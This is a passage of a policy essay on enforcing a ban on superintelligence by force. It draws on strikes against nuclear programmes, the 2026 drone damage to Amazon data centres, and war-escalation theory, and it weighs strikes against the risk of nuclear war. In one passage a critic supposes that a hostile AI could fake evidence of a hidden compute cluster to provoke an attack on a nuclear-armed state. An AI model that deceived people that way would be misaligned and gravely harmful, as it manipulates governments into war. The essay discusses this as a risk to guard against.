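Even a lawful attack achieves little if the target quickly recovers. Scher and colleagues list five precedents for Protective Actions: the sanctions on Iran, the Stuxnet computer worm, the air strikes on Iran in June 2025, the United Nations inspections in Iraq after 1991, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. They leave out Israel's raids on reactors in Iraq and Syria, which supporters of preventive strikes usually cite first. Most of these attacks caused some delay, but only the Syrian raid may have ended a programme largely on its own.

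### Osirak and the programme that followed

On 7 June 1981 Israeli jets destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France was building for Iraq near Baghdad. Israel expected Iraq to use the reactor to make plutonium for bombs. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) notes that France refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme after the raid, and that Iraq never replaced the reactor. But Osirak may not have been much of a threat, because it was poorly suited to making plutonium and France would probably have cut off its fuel if inspectors had caught Iraq cheating.

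Using new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) found in *Revisiting Osirak* that the raid on Osirak triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. It also forced Iraq to switch from making plutonium to enriching uranium, a slower and more difficult route. The new programme was grossly inefficient, but ten years later Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb.

The political scientist Dan Reiter, quoted in RealClearWorld's *The New Conventional Wisdom on Osirak?* (2012), says Iraq's nuclear programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion after Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981. The Modern War Institute at West Point describes a smaller, tenfold increase in people and money. Saddam Hussein let inspectors confirm that Osirak was gone, then spread the enrichment work over more sites.

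Amos Yadlin, who flew in the raid on Iraq's reactor and later ran Israeli military intelligence, has argued that neither Iraq's programme nor Syria's ever fully resumed after Israel's attacks. The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* replies that inspectors who entered Iraq in 1991 were surprised by how extensive the programme was. Yadlin's claim about Iraq is true of the reactor but not of the programme as a whole.

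How long the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb depends on what Saddam would have done without it. If he would have started a serious weapons programme anyway, Israel may have gained several years by closing off the plutonium route. If not, Israel gained nothing and made an Iraqi bomb more likely. In either case, the raid did not stop Iraq. Saddam lost his programme because he invaded Kuwait in 1990 and then lost a war against a large coalition.

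### Inspectors, bombers and the weapons that did not exist

American planners began the 1991 air war against Iraq with two nuclear sites on their target list. Inspectors later found more than twenty. Much of the programme survived because the planners could not target sites they did not know about.

The inspectors did better. Under the ceasefire terms, and with sanctions blocking most of Iraq's oil exports, they demolished the nuclear plants, removed the last bomb-grade fuel by 1994 and destroyed large stocks of chemical weapons. Iraq obstructed them for years and did not admit making biological weapons until 1995.

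In December 1998, after Iraq had stopped cooperating with weapons inspectors, the United States and Britain bombed about a hundred sites over four days. American commanders estimated that the strikes had set back Iraq's missile programme by a year or two. Investigators who searched the country after 2003 concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991, so the strikes did not delay a nuclear weapon. The attackers also lost their best source of information as a result of the bombing. The inspectors had left just before it began, and Iraq kept them out for almost four years.

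During those years Western governments relied on satellite pictures, purchase records and defectors. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They relied heavily on its orders for aluminium tubes. Most of the agencies thought the tubes were for centrifuges, but Iraq wanted them for rockets. They also believed an informant, codenamed Curveball, who had invented a story about mobile germ laboratories. Inspectors returned that November, and in early March 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reported finding no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded two weeks later and found no stockpiles of banned weapons. The war and the violence that followed killed more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians and nearly 4,500 American troops.

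A presidential commission later called the agencies "dead wrong". They erred partly because they had missed Iraq's real programme before 1991 and did not want to be fooled again. Saddam was also reluctant to prove that he had disarmed, because he wanted Iran to fear him. An enforcer of a ban on ASI could easily make the same mistakes. AI chips have many more innocent uses than aluminium tubes, and a government might want its neighbours to think it was close to superintelligence. The MIRI draft lets each member act on its own reading of the evidence, as the United States did in 2003.

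### Syria's reactor

On 6 September 2007 Israel bombed a building at al-Kibar in eastern Syria. American officials later published photographs indicating that it was a nearly finished reactor of a North Korean design suited to making plutonium. Syria denied this, cleared the rubble and put up a new building on the site. It let IAEA inspectors visit once, in 2008, and then refused further access. The agency concluded in 2011 that the destroyed building had very likely been a reactor.

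Syria is not known to have tried again, which makes this the most successful strike on record. Fuhrmann and Kreps point out that Syria, like Iraq in 1981, had concentrated its facilities in one place. It also depended on foreign help that it could not easily replace. Civil war broke out in 2011, and the Islamic State later captured the area around the site, so it might have seized a reactor there. But the war also makes it impossible to know whether President Assad would otherwise have rebuilt the reactor.

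### Iran from Stuxnet to the war of 2026

Stuxnet, which the United States and Israel reportedly developed together, made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant spin at damaging speeds while the control screens showed normal readings. It probably wrecked about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 machines there in 2009 and 2010. Iran replaced them within months. Estimates of the delay range from almost nothing to about two years, and the high figure came from officials in the government that launched the attack.

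Sanctions and bargaining achieved more for a while. The Security Council first imposed sanctions on Iran in 2006. In a 2015 agreement, Iran accepted close inspection, removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges and shipped out most of its enriched uranium in return for sanctions relief. American officials estimated that this lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough uranium for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. The United States abandoned the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the agreement's limits the next year. In April 2021, two days after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade.

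By June 2025 Iran had about 441 kilograms of this material, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further, according to the IAEA estimate reported in EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). Israel attacked on 13 June, and the United States joined in nine days later with strikes that included the underground plant at Fordow. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the attacks destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that they had set Iran's programme back by a few months, but the Pentagon later said one to two years.

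The attackers also lost track of the uranium. The day before the bombing, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and IAEA inspectors had planned to visit it on the day the attack began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential IAEA report of November 2026 in which the agency said it still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, has said that much of the most highly enriched uranium is probably in tunnels at Isfahan, but nobody has been able to check.

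The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, less than nine months after the first bombing. The new fighting also hit nuclear facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. An interim deal to end the war seemed likely to bring the inspectors back. ABC News' *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's sites* (2026) reported in June that IAEA chief Rafael Grossi expected visits to the enrichment sites. But Iran's deputy foreign minister said there were no plans to allow them, according to Reuters' *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026).

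By late November no inspector had entered any of the sites bombed in 2025. The only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station. Iran cited security concerns and an American offer of rewards for nuclear information, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). In early December PressTV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026) quoted Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, as saying the country would rebuild its damaged installations with its own expertise. The Iranian state owns PressTV, so this may be partly bravado.

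Iran has lost a great deal of equipment and is not known to have built a bomb, which supporters of the strikes can fairly count as a success so far. But eighteen months after the bombing, the IAEA no longer knows how much highly enriched uranium Iran has.

### North Korea and Libya

The United States considered bombing North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon in 1994 but negotiated instead. Under the Agreed Framework, North Korea froze its plutonium production for eight years in return for fuel oil and a promise of new reactors. It also secretly began work on uranium enrichment. The deal collapsed in 2002, and North Korea tested its first bomb in October 2006. It has tested five more since then, despite ever tighter UN sanctions.

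Supporters of force can say that this is what happens when nobody attacks. However, the Security Council imposed its main sanctions only after the first test, so the case shows that sanctions failed to take away a bomb North Korea already had. It is weaker evidence on whether earlier sanctions could have prevented the bomb. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 Belfer Center policy brief by Braut-Hegghammer, cites the freeze as evidence that engagement works better than isolation. That is too generous to a deal that North Korea was cheating on, although eight years without new plutonium is a longer delay than anyone has shown for Stuxnet.

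American governments have usually decided against striking strong opponents. They considered attacking China's nuclear sites before its first test in 1964 and chose not to. According to HuffPost, they held back in such cases because an attack would start a destructive conventional war at once, and they feared that more than the risk of a nuclear war later. As a result, nearly all the evidence about strikes comes from attacks on countries that could not hit back very hard.

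Libya gave up its nuclear programme without being bombed for it. In December 2003, after years of sanctions and months of secret talks, Muammar Gaddafi handed over his centrifuges and a bomb design. The invasion of Iraq earlier that year may have frightened him into it. *The Begin Doctrine*, a paper from the Israeli security institute INSS, uses Libya as an example of a better outcome that a government may lose by attacking too soon. But in 2011 NATO bombed Gaddafi's forces during an uprising, and rebels killed him. North Korean officials have since cited his fate as a reason to keep their weapons. A state that surrenders its AI chips would want some assurance that nobody would attack it afterwards.

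### What the comparative studies found

Fuhrmann and Kreps collected every attack they could find on a nuclear programme since 1941, along with the cases in which a government seriously considered one. Their study of consequences covers sixteen attacks between 1942 and 2007, beginning with Allied efforts to keep heavy water from Germany. Only two, on Osirak and al-Kibar, took place in peacetime. Fuhrmann and Kreps found that these two delayed the target's programme only modestly. Wartime attacks were less effective because they often missed, or because the attackers did not know where the important sites were.

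Fuhrmann and Kreps's study covers so few cases that it is closer to careful history than to statistics. It also counts the attack on Osirak as having delayed Iraq's programme, which Braut-Hegghammer's evidence makes debatable. But the study did lead to some useful predictions about Iran in 2012. Fuhrmann and Kreps expected a strike to achieve less there because Iran had spread out its facilities, might have secret ones, and had enough trained people to rebuild without foreign help.

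They also found that strikes tend to work best when the target is still far from a bomb, which is when international law gives the least support for attacking. Braut-Hegghammer suggests a similar pattern, as a plausible but untested hypothesis. A state with little nuclear infrastructure may decide that rebuilding is too expensive. One that has already mastered the technology has more to lose by stopping and can rebuild faster, so an attack may persuade it to build a bomb.

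Fuhrmann and Kreps report in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* that the prospect of retaliation or condemnation has not deterred states from attacking. States are influenced more by whether they expect the target to use nuclear weapons or otherwise behave aggressively, and nearly all attackers had already fought the target. With ASI, the danger would come from the machine, so an enforcer might have to be willing to bomb a country it had never fought and did not regard as hostile, which governments have almost never done.

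### Data centres under fire

Iran's drone strikes on Amazon's data centres in March 2026 are the best evidence so far of how well data centres withstand attack. Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers* describes them as part of an Iranian barrage against Gulf states after American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Drones hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates directly, and another landed near a site in Bahrain. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services, wrote on its online dashboard that the strikes had damaged the structures and disrupted the power supply, and that firefighting had caused water damage in some cases.

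The damage lasted much longer than Amazon first expected. At the end of April it thought repairs would take several months (Arab News, *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*, 2026). In September it gave up on part of the network. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reports that AWS could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of its three "availability zones" in the Emirates. These zones are groups of data centres with separate power supplies, meant to keep a failure in one from affecting the others. *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (InfoQ, 2026) explains that the damage in Bahrain covered several zones and exceeded what AWS had designed its services to withstand.

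A few drones put commercial data centres out of action for at least six months. Enforcers would have far heavier weapons. They could also destroy only the electrical transformers, which often take two years or more to replace. But Amazon had capacity elsewhere and little reason to hurry back into a war zone, whereas a government that thought its future depended on a training run would try harder to restore its data centres.

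Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026) reports that customers who could move their work shifted it to other regions. Ukraine did the same on a larger scale in 2022. It had already begun copying its records to servers abroad when a Russian cruise missile hit a government data centre early in the invasion. The Emirates are now considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Iran put its enrichment plant at Fordow under a mountain for the same reason, to protect it from attack. Attackers could still shut down a buried data centre by hitting its power lines or cooling equipment without reaching the chips, though the owner could then repair the damage.

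### How much delay a strike would buy

A trained model is much easier to save from an attack than a centrifuge hall. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. Developers also regularly save copies of a model during training in case something breaks. A copy with everything needed to resume training is several times larger, but its owner could still send it to another site within a day or two.

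In the earlier example, a country outside the ban needs 146 days to perform 10^26 FLOP on 20,000 chips. Suppose an enforcer bombs the data centre on day 100, when 46 days of work remain, and a saved copy of the partly trained model survives elsewhere. The table shows how much later the run would finish if the owner could not buy more chips. The last column assumes the owner can adopt better training methods as they appear, at the threefold yearly rate of improvement that Scher and colleagues use.

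| Chips destroyed | Delay with the same methods | Delay with improving methods |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46 days | 38 days |
| 90% | 14 months | 8 months |
| 99% | 12.5 years | 2.3 years |

Destroying half the chips would delay the owner by only 46 days, or by 246 days if the strike also destroyed the only copy of the model and forced the owner to start again. The largest delays require the enforcer to find almost every chip and stop the owner from getting new ones.

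Most countries' AI programmes depend on foreign suppliers, which makes them more like Iraq's Osirak reactor than Iran's nuclear programme today. Iraq could not replace its reactor without France, and most countries could not replace 20,000 advanced chips if the few firms that make them refused to sell. China is the main exception because it is building its own supply chain. In almost any other country, an attack backed by an embargo could delay the programme for longer than the strikes on Iran seem to have done.

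Destroying a data centre would leave its engineers' knowledge intact. They could design a better one, and their methods would be just as useful on a hidden cluster. Israel tried to deal with this problem in Iran by killing more than a dozen nuclear scientists in June 2025. The MIRI draft's list of Protective Actions covers hardware and facilities, not people.

The nuclear record suggests that a strike on a known site delays a programme by months to a few years, and by longer if the target has little expertise and its suppliers cut it off. Force alone has rarely stopped a determined state. Iraq disarmed under inspection after losing a war, and Iran's programme shrank most clearly under an agreement. Bombing also tends to drive the work into hiding, as it did in Iraq after 1981 and may be doing in Iran now. This is a serious drawback in the nuclear case, and by the reasoning of the ban's own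 supporters it could be fatal in the case of superintelligence, because the hidden project that followed a strike would need to succeed only once.

A ban meant to last for decades might therefore require repeated attacks on the same country. If an enforcer had to strike every two years for twenty years, and each time had a 90% chance of acting before the project succeeded, it would have only about a 35% chance of acting in time on all ten occasions (0.9^10). It would do much better to use the time gained by the first strike to get inspectors into the country, which neither Israel nor the United States has managed in Iran.

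## How enforcement could lead to war

Any of those attacks could start a war, and some of the countries an enforcer might have to attack have nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky accepted this danger in his *TIME* article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*.

One critic answered by imagining the roles reversed. In this scenario, Xi Jinping decides that AI is about to kill everyone and gives the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI and ban AI research, or China will bomb Silicon Valley's data centres. The critic put the chance that Washington would comply at less than 1%. American leaders would suspect a bluff and expect surrender to invite more ultimatums, from China and from anyone else who had seen the method work. They would probably speed up their research and move it somewhere bombs could not reach. When the six months ran out, China would have to back down or attack a nuclear power.

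A coalition that had itself given up superintelligence would make a fairer demand than Xi's. The critic replied that a nuclear-armed country that refused to sign would still face an ultimatum and would have the same reasons to reject it.

Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* wrongly reported that Yudkowsky wanted to threaten countries with nuclear attack, but its main objection does not depend on that mistake. It argued that if the United States or China bombed a data centre in the other country, this "would start a war, full stop". The Pentagon had just shot down a Chinese balloon for crossing American territory, and Vice argued that neither country would react mildly to being bombed.

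Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would have promised not to retaliate against a measured Protective Action. That promise would be least reliable if the United States actually attacked a Chinese data centre, because by then the two governments would already have stopped trusting each other. The draft's threat of force is therefore better suited to weak countries outside the agreement than to the two powers the agreement depends on.

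### From an airstrike to a war

Retaliation is the most obvious danger. A leader who let foreigners bomb some of the country's most valuable buildings without responding might lose power, and so might hit back even if a war would be terrible for the country. The enforcer's leaders would then face the same pressure.

The target might also mistake a limited attack for the start of a larger one. To reach a data centre deep inside Russia or China, an enforcer would probably have to destroy radars and communications first, which is also how a full-scale war might begin. Using only conventional weapons reduces this danger but does not remove it. In 2006 the Pentagon asked Congress to pay for conventional warheads on some of its submarine-launched Trident missiles, which normally carry nuclear warheads. Congress refused to fund their deployment, largely because Russia might mistake a launch for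 a nuclear attack.

An enforcer could also bomb a site that had nothing to do with ASI, since innocent sites that look suspicious will usually outnumber guilty ones. Iran says its nuclear programme is peaceful, but it would say the same if it wanted a bomb. Such uncertainty can lead to a preventive war whether or not the target is doing what the attacker fears. The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro explain the 2003 invasion of Iraq this way, in research discussed in Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*. An innocent government would know that the stated reason for the attack was false. It might well conclude that the enforcer wanted to overthrow it, and fight for its survival.

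Someone might deliberately cause a false alarm. The critic who imagined Xi's ultimatum suggested that a hostile AI could fake evidence of a hidden cluster in a nuclear-armed country to provoke humans into attacking it. A government could fake similar evidence against a neighbour.

The threat of attack also gives the owner of a forbidden project a reason to hurry, and perhaps to skip safety tests. If an enforcer gave thirty days' notice, the 20,000 chips in the earlier example could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP before the attack, twenty times the Strict Threshold. The enforcer would know this and might prefer to give no notice.

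The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), illustrates this kind of problem with two gunslingers. Each prefers peace to a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to leave him alone. Expecting to meet again does not help them, because whoever is killed cannot retaliate later. Fearon doubts that such reasoning often causes wars by itself. European leaders greatly overrated the advantage of attacking first in July 1914, but he does not find even them arguing that one side would always want to attack. He thinks first-strike advantages mostly make other disputes harder to settle.

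Finally, a ban could easily spread nuclear weapons, because governments might seek them to protect their data centres. Yudkowsky's rule that nuclear-armed states get no exemption from the ban would remove this incentive if everyone believed it would be enforced. But governments would look at what enforcers have done in the past. Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when other countries bombed their nuclear programmes, whereas the United States considered attacking China in 1964 and North Korea in 1994 and decided against both.

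### Threats that leave something to chance

The American economist Thomas Schelling worked out much of the theory of such threats during the Cold War. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), he observes that the hard part of threatening war is "to keep it from sounding like a bluff". Nobody thought Churchill had to recalculate the costs before promising to fight on the beaches, because armies are expected to defend their own country. The decision to go to war with Germany over Poland was less automatic. For most of the coalition's members, fighting over a data centre on another continent would be more like fighting over Poland.

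A threat to start a nuclear war is especially hard to believe, because carrying it out would be close to suicide. Schelling's answer was the "threat that leaves something to chance". A government that would never choose nuclear war might still do something that could get out of control, such as mobilising its forces or imposing a blockade. Others can believe that it would accept a 2% risk of disaster, even if they would not believe a threat to cause the disaster deliberately. Both sides bear the risk, and the one less willing to bear it gives way. A sensible government therefore takes the smallest risk that will work.

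Yudkowsky's proposal differs in that he wants the missile to destroy the building and treats the nuclear risk as an unwelcome side effect. But the other country's leaders would still be in a contest over who could tolerate more risk. A coalition convinced that ASI would kill everyone could tolerate a great deal, and so could a government that thought its survival depended on having ASI. That government could also increase the risk itself by putting its missiles on alert. Repeated strikes would add to the danger. If each carried a 2% chance of nuclear war, ten would carry about an 18% chance.

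Schelling also distinguished deterring an opponent from compelling one. A government that wants to prevent a data centre from being built can issue a warning and wait, but to close one that is already running, it has to set a deadline, and the owner has to give in publicly. An enforcer would therefore do better to make its threat before anyone starts building.

Even then, the owner could advance in small steps, none of which seemed worth a war. The Strict Threshold gives the enforcer a clear line to defend, but it is far below the compute used to train the most capable existing models. Bombing a nuclear power over a training run slightly above 10^24 FLOP would look reckless, but allowing the run would make the enforcer's next threat less credible.

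### When a rising power cannot bind itself

War wastes lives and wealth, so two governments that expect the same result should both prefer a deal that reflects it. One of Fearon's main explanations for why they sometimes fight anyway is that a country gaining strength cannot bind its future conduct. It may promise its rival a fair share of what they are contesting, but once it is strong enough it has no reason to keep the promise. The declining country may attack now because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it never expects to be invaded.

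Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows how large a change in power must be to lead to war. Suppose the rising country's chance of winning a war is about to increase by Δ, and a war would destroy a fraction d of what the two countries are contesting. If both care about the future almost as much as the present, the declining country prefers to fight now when Δ × (1 − d) is greater than d.

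If war would destroy 20% of what is at stake, an expected shift of more than 25 percentage points makes attacking worthwhile. If war would destroy half or more, no shift is large enough, because the shift cannot exceed 100 points. By this reasoning, a rival's progress towards ASI might justify a short, limited war but never a full nuclear one. However, a war that leaders intended to keep limited could still escalate into a full nuclear war.

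*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to ASI. It estimates a better than even chance that a country that developed ASI alone would gain a decisive advantage over all others. Nobody could then punish that country for breaking its earlier promises. Other countries might accept its ASI if they were sure of sharing the benefits. Since they could not be sure, they might attack first. Governments would also have trouble judging how close a rival was to ASI, since satellites can show the size of a data centre but not which algorithms it runs.

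Yudkowsky's fear that ASI would kill everyone makes the problem worse, because it removes the upper limit in Powell's formula. That limit depends on the declining country keeping something if it stays at peace, and it would keep nothing if all its people died. Someone certain that ASI would be lethal could prefer almost any war that had a chance of stopping it.

These arguments also support a ban. If nobody limits AI, the same fears could lead the United States or China to attack the other during the race, which Scher and colleagues count among the dangers of letting development continue. Fearon notes that a rising country may avoid an attack by limiting the sources of its new strength. In older European diplomacy, a state that gained territory sometimes let its rivals gain some too, for much the same reason. Verified limits on chips could serve this purpose for AI. Critics should compare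 the wars a ban might cause with those a race might cause, though nobody has a reliable estimate of either.

### Yudkowsky's reply and its limits

Yudkowsky returned to the danger of war in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, using the example of an illegal data centre in North Korea. If the country's leaders ignored a plain warning, he would destroy the building with conventional weapons. He would strike despite the risk of nuclear retaliation, because holding back would let North Korea "shatter a setup that protects all life on Earth".

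Yudkowsky supports his preference for explicit threats with two wars that may have begun with a misread warning. On one account, Hitler read Britain's 1939 warnings about Poland without letting professional diplomats explain them, and mistook the polite wording for weakness. Saddam Hussein is said to have made a similar mistake about the United States before he invaded Kuwait in 1990. Yudkowsky had argued in 2023 that clarity would matter even if the coalition was wrong about superintelligence, because other governments would still need to know what it believed and how it would act.

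A coalition that means to attack should say so, but the target also has to believe it, and Fearon explains why a plain statement is often not enough. On 21 July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military action against Serbia. Three days earlier, Germany's foreign secretary had written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Russia would have had reason to give the same warning if it had been bluffing, so Berlin could learn very little from it.

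According to Fearon, a signal is informative only if a bluffer might not want to send it. Examples include mobilising troops, signing an alliance, and making a public promise that a leader would be punished at home for breaking. Some of these signals are dangerous. Mobilisation, for example, can start the war it was meant to prevent.

A coalition enforcing a ban on ASI could offer unusually strong evidence that it feared ASI, because its members would already have stopped their own largest projects. A government that only wanted to hold back its rivals would be unlikely to do so much damage to its own AI industry, in which Nvidia alone was worth about $4.5 trillion when Yudkowsky wrote his essay. Stopping these projects would be weaker evidence that the coalition would fight a nuclear power.

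Some wars also begin between governments that understand each other well. In Powell's account of the approach of war in 1939, as British leaders became surer of what Hitler wanted, they became surer that they could not satisfy him, so war became more likely as their uncertainty fell. Powell grants that Hitler may have doubted that Britain would fight for Poland after it had given way over Czechoslovakia. But he finds it much harder to attribute Germany's air offensive against Britain in the summer of 1940 to such doubt. A clear warning would not stop a government that believed it and still preferred war to giving up its AI project.

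Yudkowsky's example, North Korea, is the nuclear-armed state against which a ban would be easiest to enforce. It has about fifty bombs, the United States and China would be united against it, and it depends on China for most of its trade. But in 2023 Yudkowsky said that the coalition should also be willing to bomb a data centre in Russia, which has more than 4,000 nuclear warheads.

### When a strike averts more than it risks

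An example with invented numbers shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of reaching ASI, and a strike would halve that chance. Suppose the strike also has a 2% chance of causing a nuclear war, and count such a war as half as bad as human extinction. If extinction is a loss of 100 points, the expected loss from nuclear war is 0.02 × 50, or 1 point.

If ASI is 95% likely to kill everyone, the strike averts a loss of 0.05 × 0.95 × 100, or 4.75 points, and is clearly worth the risk. At 10%, it averts only 0.5 points and does more harm than good. The expected harm and benefit are equal at 20%. The table changes one input at a time.

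| Change to the example | Loss averted if ASI is 95% likely to be fatal | Loss averted if ASI is 10% likely to be fatal | Loss caused | How likely ASI must be to be fatal for the strike to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.75 | 0.5 | 1 | 20% |
| The project has only a 1% chance of reaching ASI | 0.48 | 0.05 | 1 | It never does |
| The strike cuts the project's chance only from 10% to 9% | 0.95 | 0.1 | 1 | 100% |
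| The chance of nuclear war is 0.2% | 4.75 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2% |
| The chance of nuclear war is 10% | 4.75 | 0.5 | 5 | 100% |
| The war is a hundredth as bad as extinction | 4.75 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.4% |

A reader of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* commented that most people would call the proposal deranged if the risk from AI were about 1%, but would join the fight against AI if it were 50% or more. The table only partly supports this. If a strike had a 10% chance of starting a nuclear war, even someone nearly as pessimistic as Yudkowsky should oppose it. If the war would be a hundredth as bad as extinction, perhaps about 80 million deaths, someone who put the danger from ASI at 1% should support the strike. The last row may be closer to the North Korean case, and the row above it to an attack on Russia.

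Expert opinion about ASI does not settle the matter. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. That same year, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, which is the break-even point in the first row.

The quality of the evidence matters as much. In the earlier example of false alarms, a flagged site had about an 8% chance of being guilty. Suppose guilty sites have a 10% chance of reaching ASI and innocent sites have none. Even if ASI is 95% likely to be fatal, striking a flagged site averts an expected 0.38 points of risk, less than the 1 point the strike adds. Yudkowsky's own estimate of the danger would therefore not justify attacking a nuclear power on the result of a single test.

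People also disagree about how to compare a nuclear war with extinction. If only people alive today count, a war that killed four billion of them would be about half as bad as extinction. But the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that the last few deaths would matter far more than the same number of earlier ones, because they would leave no survivors to rebuild and have descendants. Anyone who agrees will consider even a very large nuclear war much less than half as bad as extinction, and will accept more risk of such a war to prevent extinction.

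The critic who imagined Xi's ultimatum pointed out that the danger from AI could also change. Governments frightened enough to risk nuclear war would presumably spend enormous sums on making AI safe, which might make superintelligence less likely to kill everyone. This would help less if a reckless government ran the forbidden project and ignored the research. The example also leaves out the people the strike would kill, and the chance that survivors would rebuild in a hurry and make superintelligence more likely.

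### A treaty that passes and a strike that fails

A treaty can be worth having even if a particular strike to enforce it would not be worth carrying out. Suppose a ban lowers the chance that anyone builds ASI over the next few decades from 50% to 10%, and has a 10% chance of requiring a strike like the one in the first row. If ASI is 10% likely to be fatal, the ban averts an expected loss of 4 points (40 × 0.1). The possible strike adds an expected loss of only 0.1 points (0.1 × 1), because the threat of a strike is usually enough.

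If the threat fails to stop a project, leaders who think ASI is 10% likely to be fatal would have to decide whether to launch a strike that would avert 0.5 points of risk and add 1. On these numbers they should let the project continue, and its owners can work this out in advance. The treaty might then lower the chance of ASI less than its supporters hoped, because its members would have good reason not to carry out the threat it depends on.

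The leaders might still strike to save the treaty. If letting the violation pass had a one in four chance of destroying the ban, the strike would avert another point (0.25 × 4), for a total of 1.5 points. Yudkowsky has this danger in mind when he refuses to let North Korea shatter the setup. But governments have fought bad wars for similar reasons. Fearon notes that scholars sometimes explain the American interventions in Korea and Vietnam as efforts to protect a reputation. The main American alliances survived defeat in Vietnam, so leaders deciding whether to bomb a data centre could easily overestimate how much the treaty depended on the strike.

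## Who would enforce the ban: one power, a coalition or the Security Council

How often a ban would lead to bombing depends partly on who enforces it, because some governments fear superintelligence more than others. The table compares four candidates, assuming each works about as well as its supporters could hope.

| Enforcer | Who decides | Who can block it | Speed | Whom it can coerce | Why others might accept it |
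|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dominant state | Its own leaders | Nobody outside it | Days | Weak states, and nuclear powers only at great risk | It protects them and has stopped its own projects |
| Coalition led by the United States and China, as in the MIRI draft | Both leaders on inspections and rules, any member on force | Either leader on inspections and rules, nobody on force | A day for an inspection once both agree | Almost anyone except the two leaders | Members keep their access to AI chips, and outsiders have no rival power to turn to |
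| UN Security Council | Nine of its 15 members | Any of the five permanent members | Days to months | States without a veto or a friend who has one | The UN Charter already binds them |
| World authority | Its own officials | No single state | Days, but perhaps decades to create | Everyone, if it controls the chips or outguns every state | The great powers obey the same rules |

### One dominant state

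Britain acted as the sole enforcer in the nineteenth century, when it tried to end the Atlantic slave trade. Parliament outlawed the trade for British subjects in 1807, and over the next half-century the Royal Navy seized about 1,600 slave ships and freed about 150,000 people. In 1850 Britain sent warships into Brazilian ports to capture and burn slave ships, and Brazil banned the trade within months. Britain needed nobody's permission, and it had stopped its own traders first, which made its demands easier to defend.

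But slavers still carried more than two million people across the Atlantic after 1807. Many slavers flew the American flag, because the United States refused to let British officers search its ships in peacetime until 1862. Britain had the world's strongest navy but still had to wait for American consent. The ban on slave trading saved a great many people even though it was often broken, but supporters of a ban on superintelligence would not expect the same of a ban that was often broken.

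The United States is the obvious candidate to enforce the ban today, since it has the longest military reach and a strong hold on the supply of chips. But Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The United States would therefore have to coerce China, a nuclear power, almost immediately.

American export controls are currently the closest thing to enforcement by one state. In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened them again and extended them to chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres, AsiaOne reported. The stated aim is to keep America's lead, so China has no reason to see the controls as protection for everybody. They would look different if American laboratories had also stopped developing superintelligence and let foreigners verify it. A state could also become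 dominant by building superintelligence first and forbidding it to everyone else, but that state would itself be breaking the ban.

### The Security Council

The Security Council already has most of the legal powers an enforcer would need. It can order sanctions, authorise force and make general rules. In 2004 it ordered all countries to pass laws keeping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists, whether or not they had signed the treaties on those weapons. It could impose limits on AI training in the same way, even on countries that had not joined the agreement.

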